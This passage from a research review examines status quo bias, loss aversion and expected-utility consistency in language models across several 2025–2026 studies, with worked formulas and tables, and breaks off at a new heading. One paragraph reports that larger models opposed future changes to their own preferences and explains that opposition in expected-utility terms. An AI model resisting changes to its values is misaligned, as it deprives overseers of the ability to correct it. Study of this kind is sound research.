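In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, copy human choices. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, so that the models could not have learned a preference between them.

The prompt gave a one-to-one exchange rate but described people as treating the currencies differently, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. Half of the 400 sessions swapped the names. The model chose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and a sure 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. Because the currencies are equal in value, the lottery is always worth 10 units, so a sure 10 is just as good and a sure 8 or 5 is worse.

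When the sure amount was 10 units, the model followed the human preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sure amount in the currency people preferred but not in the other one. When the sure amount was only 5 units, it still did so in 17% of sessions.

A real preference for one currency could justify some of these choices. Suppose a Tenit is worth v Tanas to the chooser. If we ignore attitudes to risk, the lottery is worth 5v + 5 and a sure 8 Tenits is worth 8v, so the sure amount is better only if v is above 1.67. The human choices in the prompt imply only that v is above 1.09. A sure 5 Tenits is worth 5v, which is always less than the lottery's 5v + 5. Even a very cautious chooser should refuse the 5 Tenits unless a Tenit is worth more than two Tanas, because otherwise both lottery prizes are at least as good as 5 Tenits.

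In a second study, the prompt reversed the amounts, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who considers the currencies equal would also choose the larger amount, so these choices are no evidence of a preference for Tenits. The models still favoured the chosen currency. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations. For the first study, the paper gives the effect as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another. In its written answers, GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

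Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical. But the second prompt still stated that people treat the currencies differently, which gave the models some reason to look for a preference in the examples.

### Results from loss-averse and gain-seeking people

In the third study, the models considered six coin tosses, each paying $6 on tails and costing between $2 and $7 on heads. Before deciding which to accept, the models read the results of a fictitious experiment in which people were either loss-averse or gain-seeking.

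| Loss on heads | Expected value of the toss | Loss-averse people who accepted | Gain-seeking people who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.00 | 60% | 100% |
| $3 | $1.50 | 50% | 90% |
| $4 | $1.00 | 45% | 85% |
| $5 | $0.50 | 40% | 80% |
| $6 | $0 | 25% | 65% |
| $7 | −$0.50 | 0% | 40% |

The researchers summarised each session with a coefficient, λ, which shows how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. They divided $6 by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest loss it accepted, and averaged the two results. A model that accepts a $4 loss but refuses a $5 loss has

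λ = (6/5 + 6/4) ÷ 2 = 1.35

The toss with a $6 loss is worth nothing on average, so a chooser who only wants the highest expected payout can take it or refuse it, and scores 1.10 or 0.93 depending on that choice.

| Model | λ after reading about loss-averse people | λ after reading about gain-seeking people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.22–1.26 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 | 0.93–0.94 |

Qwen's scores are almost exactly what it would get by following the majority. A chooser who accepts the $3 loss and refuses the $4 loss scores 1.75, and one who accepts $6 and refuses $7 scores 0.93. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but stayed closer to the highest expected payout. Copying the majority did no harm in the gain-seeking condition because the majority there happened to choose well.

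Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as a sign of shallow copying, since the behaviour of 43 people could be due to chance. But even the large sample adds no information about which tosses are worth taking, because the prompt already contains the odds and the payoffs.

The researchers also tried to reduce the copying by asking GPT-4o to answer all six lotteries together instead of one after another, which sometimes helps people. The human results affected its choices only at the $6 loss, where refusing costs nothing on average. (The paper calls this a rerun of the second study, but the lotteries it describes belong to the third.) Seeing all the lotteries together may have made it easier to compare their payoffs. A similar prompt for status quo bias could show the same decision several times, each time with a different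 option as the status quo.

### Research on bias as a source of bias

In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of one of three reviews that combine earlier experiments on loss aversion. The reviews' estimates of λ in people were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after reading the first abstract, 1.04 after the third and 1.09 with no abstract. Qwen's was 1.17 after the first and 1.05 after the third. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 after the first and 1.08 after the third.

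The models showed the strongest loss aversion when given the abstract of a review that describes it as a bias, so Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. However, the models were told to answer using only the information in the text, which weakens this conclusion. Given only an abstract about people who dislike losses, a model could reasonably interpret that instruction as a request to choose like those people.

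*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports a similar effect. When three questions about risky choices included the main findings of a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. Copying these findings is a better explanation than the study's suggestion that too much information gets in the way of rational answers. The study's four-step guide to rational choice also lengthened the prompt, but it did not help or do as much damage as the human findings.

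Both studies supplied the research in the prompt, so they show that a model can follow a description of biased behaviour, but not that it recalls one unprompted. They therefore do not settle the memorisation objection to the road safety test.

### From loss aversion to status quo bias

Loss aversion is a common explanation of status quo bias in people. If the current option is the reference point, the state from which a chooser counts gains and losses, then any change means giving something up. A chooser whose utility is otherwise proportional to money switches only if

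gain from switching > λ × loss from switching

Suppose a new supplier charges $100 more for delivery but less for its goods. To justify switching, the goods must be more than $107 cheaper if λ is 1.07, and more than $174 cheaper if λ is 1.74. If a prompt raised λ in all of a model's decisions, it should therefore also strengthen the model's status quo bias.

The management tests by Malberg and colleagues give reason to doubt that loss aversion and status quo bias go together in models. On average, the models they tested were loss-averse but leaned away from the current option. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, the two models in the lottery studies, also leaned away from it. Either these models did not treat the current option as a reference point, or something else outweighed the effect of loss aversion.

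The lotteries also make it hard to separate status quo bias from loss aversion, because refusing a coin toss leaves the chooser with what they already have. A reluctance to change anything would therefore look like loss aversion.

The general finding that models follow reports of human choices is more likely to carry over than any value of λ. A direct test would be to tell a model that most people in its position kept their current supplier, or that most changed, and then swap which supplier is current. If models only copied human choices, they would normally favor the current option, as people do. Copying could explain why models preferred change in the management tests only if they had learned mostly from text in which managers choose change.

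### Surface wording

Some apparent biases may be specific to one prompt rather than general to the model. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,442 opinion prompts that each had many plausible answers. When a model kept giving the same answer, they changed the scenario around the question. Only about a quarter of these strong preferences persisted. The "deep" preferences that persisted were also harder to remove, whether by further training or by prompts that asked for more varied answers.

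The study measured preferences for particular answers, not for a current option, so its figure of one quarter doesn't apply directly to status quo bias. But it shows that relying on a single question, as the road safety test does, is dangerous. The management tests are more varied, but they all use the same pair of templates, so the templates' wording could affect all of them.

### Changing a model's internal activity

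In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tried to reduce bias by changing the numbers a model computes while it works on an answer. This method, called activation steering, needs access to the inside of the model, so they used it on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B but not on GPT-4o mini. It has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts with the same task but opposite guidance. For judgment biases, one prompt describes similar past cases as a reliable guide and mental shortcuts as generally reasonable. The other warns against relying on them.
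2. Record the model's activations, the numbers inside it, at the end of each prompt. Both models have 80 layers, or stages of processing, and each layer has its own activations.
3. Subtract the average activations for the second kind of prompt from the average for the first. The result, v, is a direction that is supposed to represent bias.
4. While the model answers new questions, subtract a multiple of v from the activations h in one layer: h′ = h − αv. The number α sets the strength of the change.

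The researchers tried 31 strengths and three layers for each model, with 100 test questions for each of four families of biases. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. For the judgment family, which includes status quo bias, it fell by an average of 27.9%.

However, the tests of other abilities used weaker settings. The table compares them for judgment biases.

| Model | Strength for the 27.9% result | Strength in the ability tests | Fall in bias score at that strength | Average change on 25 ability tests |
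|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.062 | +0.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.135 | −19.0 points |

Llama kept its abilities at a strength 26 times lower than the one that produced the main result. Qwen lost 50.5 points on a medical exam. In an early check with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5, and to zero at 1 and above. In another check, Qwen still answered 60% of questions correctly at a strength of 2.2, so the damage must depend on the model and layer.

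Random directions reduced bias about as much as v did. At a strength of 1.5, v reduced the bias score for judgment questions by 0.121 in Llama and 0.120 in Qwen, while random directions reduced it by 0.111 and 0.123. No difference between v and random directions was statistically significant in any of the four families. The method may therefore reduce bias by disrupting the model. A model that no longer responds to the details of a prompt gives the same answer with and without the bias trigger, and the test counts this as unbiased.

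### What the pooled category hides

Huang and colleagues group status quo bias and omission bias into one category in the judgment family and report no separate steering result for either. Their examples from the dataset include status quo bias but not omission bias, so it is unclear how much we can learn about inaction from this category. The guidance in the first step is about past cases and mental shortcuts, and does not mention current options or doing nothing.

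Even a separate result for the combined category would be hard to interpret. The two biases can favour opposite choices, as in the insurance example, so the average might not change if steering weakened one and strengthened the other. The scoring is also a problem because the paper's general rule for judgment questions counts an answer as biased when it differs between the paired prompts, without specifying a direction. In the status quo tests, this rule would count both a preference for change and a preference for the current option as bias.

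### Instructions and assigned personalities

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to avoid bias. Huang and colleagues asked models to think carefully and use only objective facts and expected outcomes. This helped with some kinds of bias but lowered accuracy on judgment questions by 4.4 points. Status quo bias was among neither the five judgment biases that improved most nor the five that worsened most, so its accuracy changed by between −11.6 and +4.5 points.

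*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four models from 2024, giving them personalities as well as warnings. In the status quo test, the model chose one of four students, and the prompt described Student A as having worked with the chooser before. The table shows Student A's share of choices minus the average share for the other three students, in percentage points, first without a personality and then for the two most extreme of five personality traits.

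| Model | No personality | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +13.4 | −10.8 (openness) | +18.9 (conscientiousness) |
| GPT-4o mini | −10.1 | −14.2 (openness) | +10.8 (neuroticism) |
| Llama 3 70B | −32.0 | −31.2 (extraversion) | −22.6 (agreeableness) |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.4 | −26.5 (agreeableness) | +28.0 (conscientiousness) |

A few words about personality reversed the direction of the bias in three of the four models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini leaned furthest from Student A when they played someone open to new experiences, which fits the ordinary meaning of the trait. As with Horton's personas, the models may have been predicting what such a person would do.

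These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the status quo label. Having worked with someone is information about that person, and Student A was always the one described this way. Llama 3 70B chose Student A only 1% of the time, perhaps because it avoided the first name on the list. He and Liu also ran a neutral version, but their measure compares Student A's share with the other students' shares rather than with Student A's share under neutral framing.

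They then added a sentence telling the models to be mindful of cognitive bias. The effect of this instruction depended on the model and the personality, and in some cases the bias grew. The instruction worked best overall with conscientious personalities.

More specific warnings may work better. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) studied the tendency to expect recent trends to continue. Describing this bias in the prompt reduced it but didn't remove it, whereas further training on rational answers left no statistically significant bias. Such training needs correct answers, and decisions about a road safety budget don't have them. Developers could instead train a model to give the same answer whichever option is the status quo.

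Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) found this for stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race in ten models. A correction for status quo bias might similarly replace a bias against acting with a bias toward acting, so tests of the correction should include questions about inaction.

### Overcorrection

Telling a model to avoid status quo bias can bias it towards change instead. The model may then reject an option because it is labelled as the current one, which violates frame invariance just as much as the original bias.

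Suppose a model chooses supplier A 60% of the time under neutral framing. The table shows how it might respond to different corrections. All the shares are invented.

| Model | Chooses A when A is current | Chooses A when B is current | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| Successful correction | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Overcorrection | 45% | 75% | −30 points |
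| Correction that only makes A less attractive | 55% | 35% | +20 points |
| Correction that makes answers random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Researchers need to test prompts with A as the current supplier and prompts with B as the current supplier, or they might mistake a fall in A's share for a reduction in bias. In the third row, A's share when it is the current supplier falls from 70% to 45%, but the label now has a larger effect than before, in the opposite direction. In the fourth row, A's share also falls, but the bias hasn't changed.

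The same problem can arise when researchers measure only the size of a bias. He and Liu defined mitigation as the reduction in the bias's absolute value. When GPT-4o took on an open personality, its result went from +13.4 to −10.8 points. This counts as an improvement of about 2.5 points, even though the preference moved by 24 points and changed direction.

Self-questioning prompts carry a similar risk. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking a model to criticise its own answer, so that it can use considerations missing from its first response. But when there are only two options, the question may simply encourage the model to switch. This would look like less status quo bias if the model had first chosen the current option, and more if it had first chosen the alternative.

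Averages can also hide overcorrection. If an instruction produces an effect of +20 points on half of the questions and −20 on the other half, the average is zero although the label affects every answer. Researchers should therefore report the spread across questions as well as the average. They need the neutral version to detect the case in the last row of the table, where the label has no effect because the model has stopped distinguishing between the suppliers. If the options have known payoffs, they can also check whether the corrected model still chooses the better option.

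## Direct tests of whether models maximise expected utility

A model that changes its choice when the label "current" moves to another option violates frame invariance, but its choices may still satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when the label is fixed. Several teams have tested the axioms directly or tried to recover a model's utility function from its choices. Larger models and models that reason before answering mostly fit the theory better. None of the teams moved a status quo label, so a model could pass all their tests and still have a strong status quo bias.

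### Turning the axioms into questions

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of questions for each axiom. The model could answer A, B or "Indifferent".

- Completeness: the model chooses between the same two options twice, in opposite orders, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It fails if its preference changes with the order or if it answers that it can't compare them.
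- Transitivity: the model compares three options in pairs. In one set, it can tell a lie that saves a life, or it can tell the truth or stay silent, either of which results in a death. It fails if its choices run in a circle.
- Continuity: the model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5, its preference should switch only once.
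- Independence: a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if both pay $10 otherwise.

Scores on different axioms aren't comparable. A model that picked A or B at random would pass half of the completeness and independence questions. It would pass 75% of the transitivity questions, because only two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular. It would almost never switch exactly once in the continuity test. A model that always answered "Indifferent" would probably pass everything except continuity.

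In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt also told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the questions have correct answers. The gamble above is worth $20 on average when p is 50%, so the model should switch at that point, and a failure to do so may just be bad arithmetic. The completeness and transitivity questions often stated no goal, so they come closer to testing the model's own preferences.

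Tak and colleagues tested several families of models from 2024 and 2025, including small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more consistently than those that didn't. The paper gives the rates only in charts, so it is hard to say precisely how much reasoning helped. Tak and colleagues estimated utilities only for the reasoning models because they considered the other models' failures too serious. Making a model act afraid, angry, sad or joyful modestly lowered its compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotions lowered it more.

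A model can pass the tests without sensible reasoning, because expected utility theory applies only to its choices. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 (option A) and $30 (option B). Its written reasoning ended with a decision to answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't choose, but its final answer was B.

The researchers also found that most models preferred to bet on red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls rather than from an urn with an unknown mix. They call this ambiguity aversion, which expected utility theory doesn't allow. But a model that suspected the unknown urn had few red balls would make the same choice, and the theory permits that. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to offer a bet on black. If the model preferred the known urn for both bets, no single belief about the unknown urn could explain its choices.

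### Buying and selling the same mug

Tak and colleagues came closest to varying the status quo in a separate test of ownership. They told the model either that it had just received a new item, such as a plain coffee mug, or that it did not own one. They then asked for the minimum price it would accept as an owner or the maximum it would pay as a buyer. People usually ask more to give up an item than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. All the tested models instead gave lower prices as sellers than as buyers.

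For an item as cheap as a mug, expected utility theory predicts almost equal buying and selling prices. The reversed gap looks like the preference for change that Malberg and colleagues found in the management tests, since the models seem to value an item less when they own it. But the prompts put "minimum" and "maximum" in capitals, and these words alone could have pushed the selling price down and the buying price up.

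The researchers suspected that the models treated selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they told Qwen3-4B that the item was a gift and that somebody had asked to buy it. Its selling price was higher than when it was told that it wanted to get rid of the item, but still lower than what it would pay as a buyer. The researchers suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a fair price instead of a self-interested one.

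A better comparison would be to have a model that owns nothing choose between the mug and a sum of money. An owner deciding whether to sell also ends up with either the mug or the money, so the two choices would differ only in whether the model owns the mug at the start.

### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover the utilities implied by a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models available by February 2025, including GPT-4o, choose between pairs of them. They showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers into the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

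They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool that treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time. The researchers found the averages and variances that best matched the model's choices overall, then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit.

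The predictions improved with scale, which the researchers mostly measured by score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the largest models, circular preferences appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with 25% for a random chooser. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

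To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options. Suppose the fitted utilities of $100 and $0 are 2 and −1. An even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. If the lottery's own fitted utility is 0.8, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller in larger models. This was also true when the prompt gave no odds and the model had to judge the chances itself, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. For these lotteries, the correlation between MMLU score and error was −0.68. Larger models therefore come closer to satisfying expected utility theory, but these results don't show that they fully satisfy it.

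The errors are also hard to interpret because the two kinds of utility have different scales. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof derives the distances between utilities from choices between gambles, whereas the Thurstonian fit derives them from how often the model's answers vary. A model could rank every lottery exactly as the theory requires and still show an error because its answers are more random for some outcomes than for others.

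The strength of the main finding is also disputed. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites later stress tests in which Ajayi and colleagues still found substantial incoherence in the models' preferences.

This experiment did not vary the status quo, and its method could hide a status quo bias even if it had. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time once the researchers combine both orders, so all outcomes get the same fitted utility. If researchers moved a status quo label between the two options in the same way and combined the answers, a model that always chose the current option would also appear indifferent between all outcomes. The fitted utilities would match its combined choices perfectly, even though the label had determined each choice.

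Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. Expected utility theory can explain this opposition without status quo bias. An agent that prefers x to y expects a worse outcome, by its current preferences, if its future self will choose y. It would therefore object to the change even if nobody described its present preferences as the status quo.

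### Utility functions from accepted and refused contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment in which models decided whether to take on paid programming tasks. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The models went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and could see their earlier results. For each contract, they estimated their chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. They turned off extended reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the task before deciding.

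A chooser who only wants the highest expected profit accepts whenever the chance of success is above 50%. A more cautious one demands a higher chance. At each level of accumulated profit w, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold p that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. At the threshold, the model should be indifferent:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the thresholds determine all the other utilities. A threshold of 60% at every level of profit, for example, gives these values:

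| Profit so far | −$2 | −$1 | $0 | $1 | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −3.75 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |

Each extra dollar adds only two-thirds as much utility as the one before, so this chooser is averse to risk.

The models' decisions followed the thresholds closely, and the researchers conclude that the models were approximately rational given their own estimates of success. But those estimates were too optimistic, which led to poor decisions. The models could solve only half of the tasks, yet they predicted a higher success rate even after repeated failures.

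However, the test is weaker than it looks. The researchers treat an increasing utility function as a sign of rationality, but the equation produces one whenever all the thresholds lie between 0 and 100%. They also chose each threshold after seeing the decisions, so a model that accepted everything would fit perfectly. Finally, the models wrote their estimate and then their decision in the same reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

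All the models were risk-averse at every level of profit, but most became less so when they had lost more than $2. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as a weak form of prospect theory. In the standard version, people become risk-seeking when they face losses relative to a reference point. An ordinary utility function can also have less risk aversion at low wealth, so the drop doesn't show that the models used zero as a reference point. Models that had lost more than $2 had also had several contracts fail, which could have affected their decisions in other ways. Starting some models with $10 would help to settle this. If the drop then appeared just below $8, the models' risk aversion would depend on losses from their starting balance.

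Declining always left the current profit unchanged, so the experiment didn't vary the status quo. A threshold above 50% could therefore reflect status quo bias, omission bias or a tendency to answer "no", rather than risk aversion. The prompt also included an instruction to decline any contract the models weren't confident about, which would raise the threshold even in a model with none of these tendencies.

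### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, but six were intermediate training versions of Olmo 3. Each model answered 324 variations ten times. To create the variations, the researchers changed the order of the options, turned gains into losses, asked for different kinds of explanation, and replaced the stated odds with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

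The models formed two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like a hypothetical player who always picks the higher expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. The order of the options hardly affected the leading reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

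Maximising the expected payoff is only one way to maximise expected utility. The last two columns below show the expected utilities for the cautious person from the coin-toss example, whose utility is the square root of the payoff.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff, A and B | Expected utility, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | 3.30 and 3.33 |
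| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | 56.6 and 59.2 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.26 and 0.40 |

This person prefers B every time, so they disagree with the payoff maximiser on two of the three questions without breaking any axiom. The low correlations for people and conversational models therefore don't show that either group violated expected utility theory.

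The same is true of the study's measure of framing. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. But a cautious chooser should prefer a certain gain of 3,500 to an 80% chance of gaining 5,000, and a certain loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. This chooser would get the lowest possible score. Winning and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so the comparison doesn't test frame invariance. The sensitivity of conversational models to the order of the options is better evidence of a violation, because reordering leaves the outcomes unchanged.

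The researchers also fitted a parameter, β, for how consistently each model or person chose the option it valued more. Choices are nearly random when β is low, and the researchers capped it at 1,000.

| Model | β with stated odds | β with payoff histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 1,000 | 128 |
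| DeepSeek-Chat | 159 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 150 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 17 |
| People | 0.49 | 9 |

The fitted values for loss aversion are less informative. GPT-5.1's value was also 1,000, although the model behaved almost exactly like the payoff maximiser. None of the questions combined a gain with a loss, so the value measures only how decisively a model chose between two losses.

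Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning separates reasoning models from conversational ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, but the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Asking for an explanation was a poor substitute for this training. Asking for one sentence of explanation moved most models closer to the payoff maximiser, while asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The study didn't separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it, and an explanation given after the choice can't improve it.

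Ge and colleagues didn't vary the status quo. The order of the options had little effect on reasoning models, so a status quo label might not affect them much either. But a model can calculate an answer from stated odds and payoffs, which it can't do for a road safety budget. The models in the management tests also reasoned before answering, and most still tended to avoid the current option.

### Tests without correct answers

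We can check whether a model's choice between two safety budgets fits its other choices, even though nobody can mark the choice itself right or wrong. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes doing this with representation theorems that, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, work for a limited number of choices. If the choices pass the right test, some utility function fits all of them, and no further test of rationality in the same sense can find a fault in them.

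Andrews describes one test for probabilities, one for preferences, and one for both together. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, then at those prices it would pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $1. The test for probabilities looks for the combination of bets that guarantees the largest loss for a given total stake. That loss, here 5 cents per ticket, is the penalty, and it is zero only if the probabilities are coherent.

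The preference test uses budgets. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on coffee and tea, and each prompt describes a different "usual order". It buys the usual order both times:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Bought | Cost of the other week's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $8 |

In each week, the model could have bought the other week's order and had $2 left. If more is better, no single utility function fits both purchases. One measure of the violation is how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink to 80% of their original size, so the penalty is 0.2. According to Andrews, an earlier study of GPT-3.5 found an average of more than 99.7% on this measure, but it used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

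The combined test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain how a model divides money between bets. Suppose rain tickets and dry-weather tickets cost the same, and a risk-averse model buys more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets. It must think rain is at least as likely as dry weather. If rain tickets then become cheaper and the model buys more dry-weather tickets than rain tickets, no fixed belief about the weather can explain both choices. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

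A developer could use the tests for training by generating many choice problems, collecting the model's answers, calculating the penalty and adjusting the model to reduce it. Andrews didn't run such training, so how well it would work is still unknown. The supporting evidence comes from related methods. For example, Betz and Richardson made a model's probabilities more coherent by training it on its own output, and Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasting results reduced contradictions without targeting them, though neither result concerns status quo bias.

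Consistency also doesn't make a model useful or well-intentioned. A forecaster that gives every day a 50% chance of rain has coherent probabilities, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide when to bring an umbrella. Andrews therefore recommends using the penalties alongside other training.

The proposal is still relevant to status quo bias because Andrews suggests rewording the same problem and counting contradictions between the answers. Developers could make status quo framing one of the variations. But the budget test would miss some obvious cases. If coffee and tea both cost $1, a model might buy seven coffees and three teas when that is the usual order, but three coffees and seven teas when that becomes the usual order. Both orders cost $10, so the test treats the model as indifferent and gives no penalty. To catch this bias, developers have to set different prices, as in the table,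 or penalise the change of answer directly.

### The missing experiment

In the earlier choice between a certain $40 and a gamble for $100, the utility of the $40 on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is the chance of winning at which the chooser is indifferent between the two. The figures below are invented.

| Framing | Chance of winning at which the model is indifferent | Utility of $40 |
|---|---|---|
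| The $40 is the status quo | 68% | 0.68 |
| Neutral | 60% | 0.60 |
| The gamble is the status quo | 52% | 0.52 |

Under each framing, the model switches once from the $40 to the gamble as the chance of winning rises, as continuity requires. Its other choices can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence too. A researcher who used only one framing would find no violations of expected utility theory. Yet with a 64% chance of winning, the model takes the gamble under neutral framing and keeps the $40 when the $40 is the status quo. Indifference can't explain this, because 64% is some distance from the switching point under both framings.

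None of the five works compared framings in this way. The decisive experiment would ask the full set of axiom questions under neutral framing and with each option in turn as the status quo. The options would keep the same descriptions but appear in varying order, and the prompt would state that switching is free. The questions would use new settings so that models couldn't recognise them, and each model would answer with and without extended reasoning.

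Researchers would score how well a model's choices satisfy the axioms under each framing before comparing its fitted utilities across framings. They would also repeat each framing several times to see how much the switching point moves by chance. If the model violated the axioms under a single framing, a shift in its fitted utilities might be noise. If it satisfied them under every framing but its switching point moved with the label, it would violate only frame invariance.

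The main version should give the model no goal, because an instruction to maximise money would determine the right choice. A second version could give that instruction to measure the cost of the bias. Under every framing, the model should then switch from a certain $40 to a chance of winning $100 once that chance exceeds 40%. If it kept $40 it already had when the chance was 50%, the mistake would cost $10 on average.

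## What a status quo effect does to expected utility models

Expected utility theory gives each option a single value. A chooser who takes A when A is the status quo and B when B is the status quo seems to need two values for each option. How serious a problem this is for the theory depends on whether the chooser has a good reason to keep the status quo, and on what we use the theory for.

### The contradiction

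Suppose a company can use carrier A or carrier B. Switching is free, and each carrier offers the same service at the same price whichever one the company uses now. When A is current, the chooser strictly prefers A, so

EU(A) > EU(B)

When B is current, the chooser strictly prefers B, so

EU(B) > EU(A)

No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. Assuming a different attitude to risk doesn't resolve this, because any utility function still assigns one value to A and one to B. A chooser who always switches carriers creates the same contradiction.

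The word "strictly" matters, because an indifferent chooser can take A one day and B the next without contradicting anything. A small bonus can rule out indifference. Suppose the chooser keeps A although B comes with a $50 rebate, and keeps B although A comes with a $50 rebate. If more money is better, then

EU(A) ≥ EU(B + $50) > EU(B) ≥ EU(A + $50) > EU(A)

and A would have to be better than itself.

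The chooser may still have one consistent utility function while A is current and another while B is current. Munro and Sugden (2001) built a theory of consumer choice on preferences that depend on a reference point in this way, and they argue that it stays close to the conventional theory. But we can no longer use choices made while A is labelled current to predict what the chooser will do when B is, or the reverse.

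### When choices are probabilistic

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so one answer of A and one of B prove nothing. What matters is how often it gives each answer. In the logit form that Horton and his co-authors used for the road safety budget, the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A) = e^d ÷ (e^d + 1)

where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B. Frame invariance now means that P(A) is the same under both labels.

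Suppose a model chooses A 60% of the time when A is current and 45% of the time when B is current. Solving the formula for d gives 0.41 in the first case and −0.20 in the second, so no single d fits both. If the label adds the same bonus, β, to whichever option is current, then

d + β = 0.41

d − β = −0.20

which gives a d of about 0.10 and a β of about 0.30. The model slightly prefers A, but the label matters more than that preference.

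The size of β is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how random the model's answers are. Varying prices as well would let us convert β into dollars. If each dollar off an option's price raises its score by 0.01, a β of 0.30 is equivalent to a $30 discount. The road safety question contains no prices, so its coefficients can't be converted this way.

Researchers also need enough answers to rule out chance. With 100 independent answers under each label, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is only about twice its standard error.

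### Good reasons to stay

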